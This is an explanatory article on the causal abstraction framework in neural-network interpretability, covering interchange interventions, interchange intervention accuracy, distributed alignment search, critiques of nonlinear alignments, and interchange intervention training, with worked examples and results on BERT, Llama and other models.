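# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions in 2022: the interpretability framework of Atticus Geiger and collaborators

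## What does it mean for a neural network to implement an algorithm?

Causal abstraction is a framework in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It defines precisely what it means for a network to implement a particular algorithm and provides an experiment to test this. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and collaborators, most of them at Stanford University, developed it in a series of papers between 2020 and 2022. In the experiment, a researcher runs the network on one input but replaces part of its internal state with the same part from a run on another input. The researcher makes the same replacement at the corresponding step of the algorithm and compares the network's output with the algorithm's.

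The experiment is necessary because different procedures can compute the same function. To add three numbers x, y and z, one can add x and y and then z, or add y and z and then x. Both orders always give the same sum. A network that adds perfectly might follow either order, or neither, and we can't tell which from its answers. Harder test questions help a little, since they can reveal that a network has only memorised a table. But Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, regarded even success on a deliberately difficult generalisation test as weak evidence about a network's internal structure, because there is no formal relationship between passing such a test and having a particular structure.

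Inspecting a network's internals does not immediately show which algorithm it implements either. A trained network is a closed, deterministic system, and anyone with a copy can follow every multiplication in it. A Stanford AI Lab blog post, which presented the programme to a wider audience in autumn 2022 (judging by the papers it cites), calls it something of a paradox that the arithmetic is fully known yet does not tell anyone whether the model is robust to a certain kind of input or treats all groups fairly. Answering such questions requires a description people can reason with and some assurance that it is faithful to the arithmetic.

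### Programs and networks as causal models

The framework represents both the algorithm and the network as structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, a set of parent variables, and a fixed rule that computes its value from its parents' values. Variables without parents are the inputs, and variables without children are the outputs.

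A program that adds three numbers fits this form. It has inputs x, y and z, an intermediate variable S1 = x + y, a second intermediate variable w = z that carries the third number forward, and an output S2 = S1 + w. A neural network also fits. Its variables are neurons, the parents of a neuron are the neurons that feed into it, and each neuron's rule is a weighted sum, usually followed by a simple nonlinear function. The program, which is small and readable, is the high-level model, and the network is the low-level model.

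An intervention on a causal model replaces the rule for one or more variables with a constant and leaves the other rules alone. Suppose the addition program is processing (1, 2, 3) and someone fixes S1 at 9. The inputs stay the same, but the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The framework defines causal structure by facts of this kind, about what would happen if a variable took another value. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, a 2022 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Geiger, Wu and colleagues treat having a certain causal structure as satisfying a number of such counterfactual statements.

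A researcher can set any neuron in a network to any value and rerun the rest of the computation, and so does not have to infer causes from incomplete observations. People who study brains or economies can rarely intervene so freely. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe the hard part as finding high-level regularities among low-level details that can be observed and manipulated but mostly do not matter.

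### The addition example

The 2021 paper explains the method with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network, like the program above, stores x + y (the variable S1) in one set of neurons, L1, and z (the variable w) in another, L2, then combines the two to get the answer. This assignment of high-level variables to sets of neurons is called the variable alignment (unrelated to "AI alignment"). The program's inputs and outputs correspond to the network's by construction, but the locations of S1 and w are guesses that the experiment tests.

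In the program, one can set S1 to 9, but nobody knows in advance which pattern of activations (the numbers that the neurons take on) would represent a 9 at L1. The interchange intervention solves this problem by copying the pattern from a run in which the sum was 9.

Suppose the base input, the one to process, is (1, 2, 3), and the source input, the one to borrow from, is (4, 5, 6). The program computes S1 = 3 on the base input and S1 = 9 on the source input. If we replace the 3 with the 9 while the program processes the base input, it returns 9 + 3 = 12. To do the same in the network, we run it on (4, 5, 6) and copy the activations at L1. We then run it on (1, 2, 3), replace the activations at L1 with the copied ones, and let the later layers finish. If the network also returns 12, it has passed for this pair of inputs. If it returns 6, the answer it would give without the replacement, then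 L1 had no influence on the answer.

The appendix to the paper describes a small network that passes. Its three hidden neurons hold x + y, z, and x + y again, and its output is the sum of the first two. The hidden values are 3, 3, 3 on the base input and 9, 6, 9 on the source input. Replacing the first neuron's base value with its source value gives 9 + 3 = 12, as predicted. Doing the same for the second neuron, which stands for w, gives 3 + 6 = 9, which matches the program's result, 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. Replacing the third leaves the output at 6.

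A single agreement proves little, because a wrong hypothesis can pass by coincidence. In this example, if a network adds y and z first and an experimenter mistakes its stored y + z for L1, the swap yields 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, which is also what the program predicts. The Stanford AI Lab post uses the same source with a base input of (1, 3, 5), which distinguishes the two. The program then predicts 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, whereas the other network would give 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Only agreement over all pairs of inputs rules out such coincidences.

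Suppose the network agrees with the program on all pairs, for S1 at L1 and for w at L2. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the activations at L1 encode the sum x + y, and that the network uses them as the program uses S1, combining them with what is stored at L2. The second conclusion holds even if the network's connections look nothing like the program's structure. In a densely connected network, every input feeds L1, including z, so the activations at L1 may well vary with z. But if the swaps all succeed, that variation doesn't affect the answer, and the program's sparse diagram is still a correct account of the dense network.

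### The formal definition

The ICML paper of 2022 has the most compact statement. Write GetVals(M, input, V) for the values that the variables V take when model M runs on an input, and M(V ← v) for the model M with V fixed at v. The interchange intervention on M with base input b and source input s is then

IntInv(M, b, s, V) = GetVals( M(V ← GetVals(M, s, V)), b, Out )

where Out stands for the output variables. Read from the inside, the formula follows the steps of the example: run M on the source, note the values of V, fix V at those values, run M on the base, and read off the output.

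Let H be the high-level model, N the network, V an intermediate variable of H, and Π(V) the set of neurons that the alignment assigns to V. The abstraction condition is that for every base input b and every source input s,

IntInv(H′, b, s, V) = κ( IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

The output map κ translates the network's output into the algorithm's vocabulary. A classifier typically produces a probability for each possible label, while the algorithm returns one label, so κ can be the function that picks the most probable label. With that choice, the condition doesn't depend on how confident the network is. A swap that lowers the probability of the right label from 99% to 51% still counts as agreement.

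H′ is the algorithm H after marginalising every variable except the inputs, the outputs and V. Marginalising a variable means removing it and substituting its rule into the rules of the variables that used it. To test S1, we remove w, and the program becomes S1 = x + y, S2 = S1 + z. To test w, we remove S1, and the program becomes w = z, S2 = x + y + w. The condition therefore tests one intermediate variable at a time. This keeps the experiments manageable, but a network that passes both tests might still disagree with the algorithm when both variables are swapped at once, each from a different source. This could happen if neurons outside the alignment also carry information about the base input.

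Real networks seldom meet the condition for every pair, so Geiger and colleagues also define a score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a model with n possible inputs,

IIA = (number of ordered pairs (b, s) for which the condition holds) / n²

The condition is met exactly when IIA over all pairs is 1. The pairs are ordered because exchanging base and source changes the experiment. With base (4, 5, 6) and source (1, 2, 3), the swap of S1 should give 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 instead of the 12 expected with the roles reversed.

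A toy network from the same paper has perfect accuracy but an IIA below 100%. The task is logical conjunction, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The algorithm copies its inputs p and q into variables V1 and V2 and returns "true" only if both are 1. The network has two hidden neurons, one computing 0.45p + 0.05q and the other 0.05p + 0.5q. It answers "true" when their sum exceeds 1, which is correct on all four possible inputs. But when V1 is aligned with the first neuron, the algorithm and the network give different answers for a swap with base (0, 1) and source (1, 0). In the algorithm, V1 becomes 1 and V2 is already 1, so the answer is "true". In the network, the first neuron contributes 0.45 and the second 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the answer is "false". To exceed 1, the network needs the 0.05 that each neuron gets from its less-weighted input, and this swap removes both contributions.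 Of the 32 swaps over the two variables, 6 fail, so the IIA is 81.25%.

With four inputs, each variable has 16 ordered pairs to check, which a computer can do instantly. Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs. Images and sentences have far too many pairs to check, so researchers estimate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on a random sample of pairs. A perfect score on the sample is good evidence that the abstraction condition holds but does not prove it, and the estimate depends on the set of inputs the sample is drawn from.

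### Why reading information out is not enough

Probing is an older and simpler way to look for an algorithm inside a network. Researchers collect the activations at some location over many inputs and train a small classifier, the probe, to use these activations to predict a variable such as x + y. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the location carries information about that variable.

A network can encode a value without using it. The 2021 paper shows this with another three-neuron adder. The first hidden neuron holds x + y, the second x + y + z and the third z, and the output copies only the second. A probe on the first neuron recovers x + y perfectly, and a probe on the third recovers z, so someone relying on probes would wrongly conclude that the network computes x + y and then adds z. In an interchange intervention with base input (1, 2, 3) and source input (4, 5, 6), replacing the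 first neuron's 3 with 9 leaves the output at 6, whereas that algorithm would output 12.

Attribution methods score how much each neuron contributes to an output. These scores measure something causal, but a single score is not enough to identify a neuron's role. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 using two neurons, one holding 3 + 4 and the other 5 + 2. Integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, correctly assigns each neuron a 7, but these scores do not show that the two neurons summarise different inputs.

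The swap test has its own weakness, since someone has to propose the alignment. A failed swap refutes only the alignment tested. The network may keep the variable somewhere else, or in different places for different inputs, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledged in 2020. A large model has too many candidate sets of neurons to test them all, and according to the Stanford AI Lab post, the group used probes and attribution scores to decide which ones to try. Probes are well suited to this because a location from which no probe can recover a variable is a poor place to start looking for it.

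### Where the definition came from

The mathematics predates its use on neural networks. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when two causal models of the same system agree about the effects of interventions. For example, one model might describe a gas by its molecules and the other by its temperature and pressure. They defined an "exact transformation" between two models as one where intervening on the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same distribution of outcomes as performing the matching intervention on the coarse model. Their example of a failure is total blood cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects on heart disease. Two diets can have the same effect on the total but opposite effects on the patient, depending on which kind they raise, so no consistent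 causal model can treat the total as a cause of heart disease.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that this definition is too permissive. If the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, and each model puts all its probability on one state, then two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other. They proposed a series of stricter notions, the strictest being constructive abstraction. It divides the low-level variables into groups, one for each high-level variable, with an optional leftover group that the high-level model ignores. Each group has its own function that maps the group's state to a value of the corresponding high-level variable. These functions also determine which interventions match, so nobody can choose the matching to suit the conclusion. Every high-level intervention must also have a low-level counterpart. Beckers and Halpern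 expected this notion to be the most useful in practice. It suits neural networks well, since a group can be any set of neurons, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still describes it as perhaps the paradigmatic notion in the field.

Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange interventions in 2020, before the method was linked to the theory of causal abstraction. They wanted to test whether BERT, a language model from Google, handled negation using a small algorithm with one intermediate variable. They took from earlier work by Icard the idea that a program can be read as a causal model, and conceded that their method was "not yet formally grounded". The 2021 paper supplied that grounding by proving that if every swap at a location succeeds, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. It also applied the method to a harder task, inference between sentences.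 The 2022 paper added a way to train networks to pass the test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory from interventions that replace a variable's rule to arbitrary transformations of the rule.

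## What did the test find in trained networks, and what does a high score show?

Geiger and colleagues chose a task with a known solution for their 2021 study of sentence inference. In Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference (MQNLI), a network takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The sentences come from a template and combine quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

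A program works out the correct answers by working up a tree. It compares the sentences word by word, combines the results into relations between phrases (for instance, "odd idea" entails "idea"), and finally determines the relation between the whole sentences. This program was an obvious hypothesis about how a successful network might solve the task.

The researchers trained two networks on the hardest version of MQNLI, whose training set has just enough examples for a simple symbolic model to work out the rest. BERT, pretrained on ordinary text, reached 88.5% accuracy on the test set. A BiLSTM, an older type of network, trained here from random weights, reached 46.3%, although it got over 99% of the training examples right. Without pretraining, BERT did little better than the BiLSTM, at about 49%. Even a network built around the task's own tree reached only 80.2%. BERT's success suggested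 that it had learned something like the tree without having it built in.

To test this, Geiger and colleagues wrote 13 simplified versions of the program, each with one intermediate variable, the relation between one pair of corresponding words or phrases. In one version, this is the relation between the objects of the two sentences. If the premise is "some baker sells some odd chair" and the hypothesis is "some baker sells some chair", "odd chair" entails "chair", and the premise entails the hypothesis. A source input whose objects are "book" and "odd book" has the reverse relation, because "odd book" entails "book". If we substitute that relation, the program outputs "neutral", since a baker who sells a chair need not sell an odd one. If BERT stores this relation at some location, copying in the activations from the same location in the source run should also change BERT's output to "neutral".

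BERT has 12 layers, each with a vector (a list of activations) for every word. For each variable, the researchers tried dozens of these vectors, mostly those for the words concerned, and reported the best.

### Measuring partial success

For each variable and location, the researchers sampled 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs. They then looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap succeeded. If each example is a point in a graph, and two points are joined when the swap succeeds in both directions, such a set is a clique, meaning that every point is joined to every other. On the examples in a clique, the program is an exact abstraction of the network. The total number of successful swaps does not identify a set of examples for which this is true.

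If the base and source inputs have the same relation between their objects, the swap doesn't change the program's answer, so even a location that has no effect on the network's answer will pass. Geiger and colleagues therefore called a pair "impactful" if the swap changes the program's answer, and counted only cliques with at least one impactful pair. A location with no effect fails every impactful swap, so it can't produce a clique that counts. But one impactful pair is a weak requirement, and the size of a clique doesn't show how many of its swaps were impactful.

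BERT's largest clique was for the relation between the object noun phrases, with 383 of the 1,000 examples at one location in the fourth layer. The BiLSTM's largest clique for that relation had 7 examples. For the other 12 variables, BERT's largest cliques ranged from 55 to 214 examples, while the BiLSTM's never exceeded 25.

So on those 383 examples, BERT computes the relation between the objects and uses it to answer. The study doesn't show what BERT does on the other 617. The 13 results together also don't show that BERT implements the whole tree, because they come from separate experiments whose cliques may contain different examples. The researchers also tested similar hypotheses, in which the variable combined one more word, or one or two fewer. These all gave smaller cliques, but the hypothesis that added the premise's subject noun still gave a clique of 372 examples, so the experiment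 barely distinguishes it from the intended one.

Probes recovered the relation between the objects from nearly every location that the researchers considered, and correcting for the probes' own ability to memorise made no real difference. Swaps, however, succeeded at only a few locations. BERT therefore carries this information in many places where it does not use it as the program would.

### Choosing the neurons

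These results depend on where the researchers looked. They swapped whole vectors, but a network doesn't have to reserve a vector, or any set of neurons, for a single variable. Suppose a network that adds three digits has two hidden neurons, A = S1 + w and B = S1 − w, where S1 is x + y and w is z as before, and it outputs A. On the base input (1, 2, 3), A and B are 6 and 0. On the source input (4, 5, 6), they are 15 and 3. Swapping S1 in the program gives 12, but swapping A in the network gives 15, swapping B gives 6, and swapping both gives 15.

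Yet the network does contain S1, which equals (A + B)/2, and w equals (A − B)/2. If we convert A and B into S1 and w, replace the base value of S1 with the source value, and convert back, A becomes 9 + 3 = 12, as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger's group introduced in 2023, learns such conversions. The researcher picks a layer and a number of dimensions, k, and the method looks for k perpendicular directions in the space of that layer's activations. Let h_b and h_s be the activations on the base and source inputs, and let the columns of the matrix R be the k directions, each of length 1. The swap then replaces h_b with

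h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

The new activations match the source run along the k directions and the base run in every other direction. An optimiser adjusts R, keeping the network's weights fixed, so that the network's output after a swap agrees with the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs.

Rotating a hidden layer's activations can reveal structure that a search over neurons misses. In the hierarchical equality task, a network receives two pairs of objects and must determine whether both pairs have the same internal relation (same or different). Geiger's group could not match the obvious algorithm to sets of neurons in a network that had learned this task, but they could match it after rotating the activations of a hidden layer (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*).

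Researchers still have to choose which layers to test with DAS, and trying many layers means training many rotations. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) narrow the search first in *PLOT*. They record how the output changes when they swap each variable in the algorithm and each candidate location in the network, then match variables to locations with similar effects. On a multiple-choice task with the language model Gemma-2-2B, running DAS only at the locations this method selected was about 20 times faster than a full search and almost as accurate.

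*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) also describes a dispute over subspace swaps. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a swap can change the answer by activating a parallel pathway instead of the intended variable. Wu and colleagues replied that these "illusions" may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the swap.

### Swapping several variables at once

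Even when its variables are matched to the right neurons, a wrong algorithm can get a perfect score if each experiment swaps only one variable. Suppose a network has five copies of a circuit that checks whether a number is between 5 and 10, and answers by majority vote. The proposed algorithm has five variables. Two check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and one checks both. The algorithm answers "yes" if at least four of the five are true.

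All five variables are true for a number in the range, and exactly two are true for any other number. Swapping one variable can lower the number of true variables from five to four or raise it from two to three, and neither change affects the algorithm's answer. One swap can't change the network's majority either. IIA is therefore 100%, although the algorithm misdescribes four of the five circuits.

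With a base input of 1 and a source input of 18, swapping the two variables that check for "at least 5" exposes the mistake. Both variables become true, which brings the count to four, so the algorithm outputs "yes". The network still outputs "no", because neither 1 nor 18 is between 5 and 10.

The 2022 definition of IIA covers one variable at a time, so it cannot detect errors of this kind. The theory paper by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, first posted in January 2023, let researchers swap several variables at once, each from its own source input. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables, so for larger algorithms researchers have to test a sample.

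Because the test compares only outputs, it also can't check whether the network stores information that the algorithm never uses. Suppose a variable stores both x + y and x, but the algorithm uses only the sum. The variable passes every swap that x + y alone would pass, even if the network has discarded x. To catch this, researchers would have to translate the network's activations into values of the variable and check those values too. The full definition of causal abstraction requires such a translation, but finding one for every variable takes more work.

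### How flexible can the alignment be?

The rotations that DAS learns are linear. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and a network might store some variables in a nonlinear form. But Sutter and colleagues proved that if any invertible map is allowed, the test becomes trivial. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it:

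- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for sentences and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so each layer retains all the information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
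- The network solves the task.

In outline, the proof works because the map itself can carry out the algorithm. Each layer retains the whole input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute any of the algorithm's variables from it and place the result in its own coordinate. An impactful swap then creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces, and the map can convert this combination back into activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires.

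Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps on networks with random weights. On the hierarchical equality task, they reached over 80% IIA in a small network. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on a task in which the model must name the person who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the right answer is "Juana". IIA was close to 100% even with random weights. A random network does not implement an algorithm for a task it can't do, so the score must have come from the map.

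Their experiments also give some evidence for linear maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a linear map came close to perfect IIA only after full training, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. They add that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task. The nonlinear maps had a clearer weakness. They worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their IIA was low when the names were absent from their training data.

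In their philosophical paper, Geiger and colleagues give generalisation as the main reason to restrict the maps. They compare the theorem with older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, a physical system implements almost any computation. But they accept that a researcher can still use a strange map to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables, and for a single, precisely defined behaviour they find it hard to see what more an explanation should provide.

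But researchers usually want to predict how a system will handle untested inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces using the general algorithm for hierarchical equality, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A map that has little to do with how the system works gives no reason to expect this. The paper suggests that linear maps may be closer to how networks work, and cites evidence that variables found with them help predict how language models handle altered versions of a task. Its authors knew of no nonlinear causal variable in a large pretrained language model, though researchers had found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks.

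A high IIA is therefore stronger evidence when the map is simple and still works on a new kind of input. The theorem weakens the 2021 results less, because that study swapped the original activations without learning a map.

### What an average can hide

An IIA of 60% could mean that an explanation is slightly wrong for every input, or right for some inputs and useless for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, reuse the graph from 2021 to distinguish these cases. They join two inputs when swaps between them succeed in both directions, look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are joined, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to them.

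In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B read a list of ten statements about people filling containers with drinks and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were joined overall, but the well-explained group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. The hypothesis failed for questions about the middle statements. The researchers used a classifier based on features of the model's internal activations to pick out new inputs on which IIA was 98%.

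A high score within a group needs the same scrutiny as any other. Li and colleagues also examined a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to represent the language spoken in a city. Overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping one English-speaking city for another should not change the language, so these swaps are not impactful in the 2021 sense and are weak evidence that the subspace represents language. Swaps between cities with different languages would have provided better evidence, but they mostly failed.

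Sampling adds further uncertainty. If researchers fix the number of random pairs, n, in advance, then with 95% confidence the true IIA is within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the measured value. This margin is about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 pairs, and reducing it to one point requires about 18,400 pairs. The guarantee no longer holds if researchers keep checking the result and stop when it looks good. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (July 2026) presents intervals that remain valid under repeated checking. They also remain valid when researchers deliberately look for failures, provided they reweight the results.

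The score also depends on which swaps researchers sample. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a smaller version that kept half the units in one layer. When each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time. At 50%, agreement fell to 69%. Asiaee acknowledges that estimating such figures precisely does not settle whether the proposed algorithm captures the network's causal structure.

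### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS in *Arithmetic in the Wild* to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than counting six steps around the circle that its representations of the months form.

They trained separate alignments for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. For the first three, IIA for the starting point and the number to be added exceeded 95% just before a particular step in layer 18, then dropped. The answer could first be swapped right after that step. Ordinary sums showed a similar pattern. If the model uses the same addition mechanism for all four tasks, swaps between tasks should work as well.

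When the researchers copied the relevant activations from a question about months into an ordinary sum, Llama gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. In the other direction, copying from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February, and swaps of this kind succeeded about as often as Llama normally answers such questions correctly. The swaps also helped explain some of Llama's mistakes. It gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but swaps into ordinary sums showed that it had often computed the correct total, 30, and then failed to turn it into a month.

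## Can a network be trained to implement a chosen algorithm?

Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues presented at ICML in 2022, uses the swap test to train a network. The researcher chooses an algorithm and the neurons that should hold its variables, then trains the network to pass the test, rather than searching for an algorithm in a network that is already trained.

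### How a training step works

Suppose we want the neurons L1 to store x + y in the network that adds three digits. We draw a base and a source input at random, say (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and run the program on the base with S1 set to its source value, 9. The result, 9 + 3 = 12, becomes the label for this training step. We then make the matching swap at L1 in the network. If the network outputs anything other than 12, we adjust its weights to bring the output closer.

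Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing these adjustments, works from the output back towards the input. Above L1 it proceeds as usual. At L1 it splits and follows both runs, because the copied activations came from the source run and the rest came from the base run. The weights below L1 therefore get two updates, one from each run.

For an algorithm H with one intermediate variable V, and a network N with weights θ, the loss is

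L(θ) = Σ Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(N_θ, b, s, Π(V)) )

where the sum runs over pairs of base input b and source input s. "Loss" can be any ordinary loss function, such as cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the right label a high probability. The output map κ from the abstraction condition is missing because the loss uses the network's raw scores for the labels. Picking the top label first would hide small improvements from the training procedure. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own loss, and the researcher adds these to the usual loss on inputs without swaps.

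### Repairing the AND network

The small network for logical conjunction answers every input correctly but fails six of its swaps. If we write its threshold of 1 as a bias of −1, a positive result means "true".

One of the failed swaps copies the first neuron's value from the source (1, 0) into a run on the base (0, 1). The network then outputs −0.05, which means "false", while the algorithm outputs "true". No single input produces this combination of hidden values, so ordinary training never corrects the network's response to it.

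One IIT update on this swap changes the first neuron's input weights from [0.45, 0.05] to [0.5012, 0.05] and the second's from [0.05, 0.5] to [0.05, 0.5512]. The bias becomes −0.9488, and the output weights rise from 1 to 1.0231 and 1.0256. (These figures match one step of gradient descent on the logistic loss with a learning rate of 0.1.) The first neuron's correction comes from the source run and the second's from the base run. The same swap now gives

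1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488 ≈ 0.13

so the network answers "true". The other five failures had also been close, with one at −0.05 and four at exactly 0, and the update fixes them too. IIA rises from 81.25% to 100%, and the network still answers all four ordinary inputs correctly.

### What zero loss guarantees

If the IIT loss is zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The proof assumes a loss function that is never negative and is zero only when the network's answer, after applying κ, equals the algorithm's. The IIT loss sums this function over all pairs of inputs, so if the sum is zero, every term is zero. The two answers then agree for every pair, which is the abstraction condition.

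The converse fails, because the repaired AND network meets the condition but has a positive loss. After the swap above, it gives "true" a probability of only about 53%. Cross-entropy never reaches zero with finite weights, since the network always gives the wrong labels some probability. A swap still succeeds if the loss on that pair is below ln 2 (about 0.69), because the right label then has a probability above one half.

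The guarantee covers only the pairs in the sum, and in practice researchers train on just a sample of pairs from the training set.

### Digits that point to other digits

Geiger and colleagues compared IIT with two other ways of using the same algorithm, on three tasks whose test examples differ systematically from the training examples. In multi-task training, small classifiers learn to read the algorithm's variables from the chosen neurons, and the network's weights change to make this easier. This encourages the network to store the variables there but does not require it to use them. In data augmentation, the researchers splice parts of two inputs together and use the algorithm to label the result.

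The input in the first task, MNIST-PVR, is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer. The answer is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. The training set leaves out certain digits in each position. For example, no training grid has a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right. A network that has learned the general rule should still answer correctly when the test grids have those digits in those positions.

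The algorithm has four variables, one for each digit in the grid. The researchers aligned them with the four quadrants of an early layer in ResNet18, an image-recognition network. Because all four variables hold a digit, the researchers also made "typed" swaps, which move a value between positions, such as from the bottom-right quadrant of the source to the top-right quadrant of the base.

| Training method | Test accuracy | IIA, training set | IIA, test set |
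|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Multi-task | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT without typed swaps | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| IIT | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| IIT with multi-task | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |

Without typed swaps, the network trained with IIT followed the algorithm almost perfectly on the training grids but hardly at all on the test grids. Typed swaps give the network cases that the training grids lack, such as its representation of a 2 in the top-right position. Data augmentation creates such cases with the images themselves, so it is a fairer comparison than standard training. IIT outperforms it by three percentage points, or five with multi-task training.

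### Commands in a grid world

In the second task, ReaSCAN, a network receives a command, such as walking to a small red circle, and a grid of objects, and must output the exact sequence of actions. The algorithm extracts the target's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the target, computes the horizontal and vertical distances to it, and produces the actions. The researchers assigned the three properties to three equal parts of one vector in the network and the two distances to the halves of another.

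They tested four kinds of generalisation. The training data included yellow circles and red squares but no commands about yellow squares ("novel colour"), and no commands about small cylinders ("novel size"). In separate experiments, they left out targets to the south-west of the agent ("novel direction") and action sequences longer than ten steps ("novel length"). The table gives the share of test examples for which the network produced exactly the right actions, averaged over three runs.

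| Training method | Novel colour | Novel size | Novel direction | Novel length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.98% | 41.67% | 0.00% | 5.72% |
| Multi-task | 76.91% | 39.46% | 0.00% | 9.05% |
| IIT | 74.12% | 65.65% | 0.26% | 10.20% |
| IIT with multi-task | 80.37% | 74.84% | 14.72% | 25.82% |

Used alone, IIT has its clearest advantage on novel sizes. Multi-task training does slightly better on novel colours, though the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Combining the two methods gives the best results throughout, but the network still fails on most examples with a new direction or length. IIA on those two tests is also low, at 11.79% and 8.49% respectively, so the network has not learned to apply the algorithm to them.

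### Inference between sentences

The third task was MQNLI, the sentence-inference task from the 2021 study. BERT had only partly represented the relations between phrases in that study, so the researchers used IIT to teach it one of these relations fully. They chose the variable for the relation between the two sentences' verb phrases, including the objects. For example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread". They aligned this variable with the vector for the first sentence's verb and tried six layers.

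IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100% from layer 6 onwards. Accuracy was lower at earlier layers, perhaps because the verb's vector did not yet contain enough information from the other words.

Data augmentation also produced perfect answers, but its IIA was very low, so the network did not need this variable at this location to answer correctly. It may still compute the same relation somewhere else. The advantage of IIT is that researchers know where the variable is because they chose its location.

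### What the researcher has to supply

IIT requires a correct account of at least part of an algorithm. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) contrasts this with a method in which a network learns about its own organisation from the effects of interventions, without a researcher supplying the structure.

The choice of neurons matters too. On MNIST-PVR, the neurons for each quadrant had to lie directly above that quadrant's digit, and layers near the output did not work. On ReaSCAN, Geiger and colleagues found that the alignment substantially affected performance and generalisation. They also found that results depended on how they paired the examples, and left this for future research. For MQNLI, they drew 20 sources for each of 50,000 base examples and tried to ensure that about half of the swaps would change the algorithm's answer, because otherwise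 many swaps would only teach the network to keep its original answer.

### Learning from another network

Two uses of IIT from 2022 require no hand-written algorithm. The first is distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2022) matched layers of a student with layers of a 12-layer BERT teacher and made the same swap in both. They trained the student to give the teacher's output after the swap, in addition to the usual imitation.

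Adding the swaps raised a six-layer student's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 75.80 to 77.14 when it was trained on a small corpus. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts hidden words, fell from 15.69 to 13.45. The student kept 97% of the GLUE score of a standard student trained on about 33 times as much text, but ordinary distillation on the small corpus already keeps 95% without the swaps.

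The second use is to explain an existing classifier by training a "proxy" to imitate it. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) does this for a classifier that rates restaurant reviews, to estimate how its rating would change if, for example, the service had been good instead of bad. Human editors had already rewritten many reviews to make such changes. The researchers reserved a group of neurons in the proxy for each of four concepts: food, service, noise and ambiance. They ran the proxy on the original review, replaced the values of its "service" neurons with those from an unrelated review that praised the service, and trained it to output the classifier's rating of the edited review. The proxy gets no other information about the change in service, so it has to learn to store information about service in the reserved neurons.

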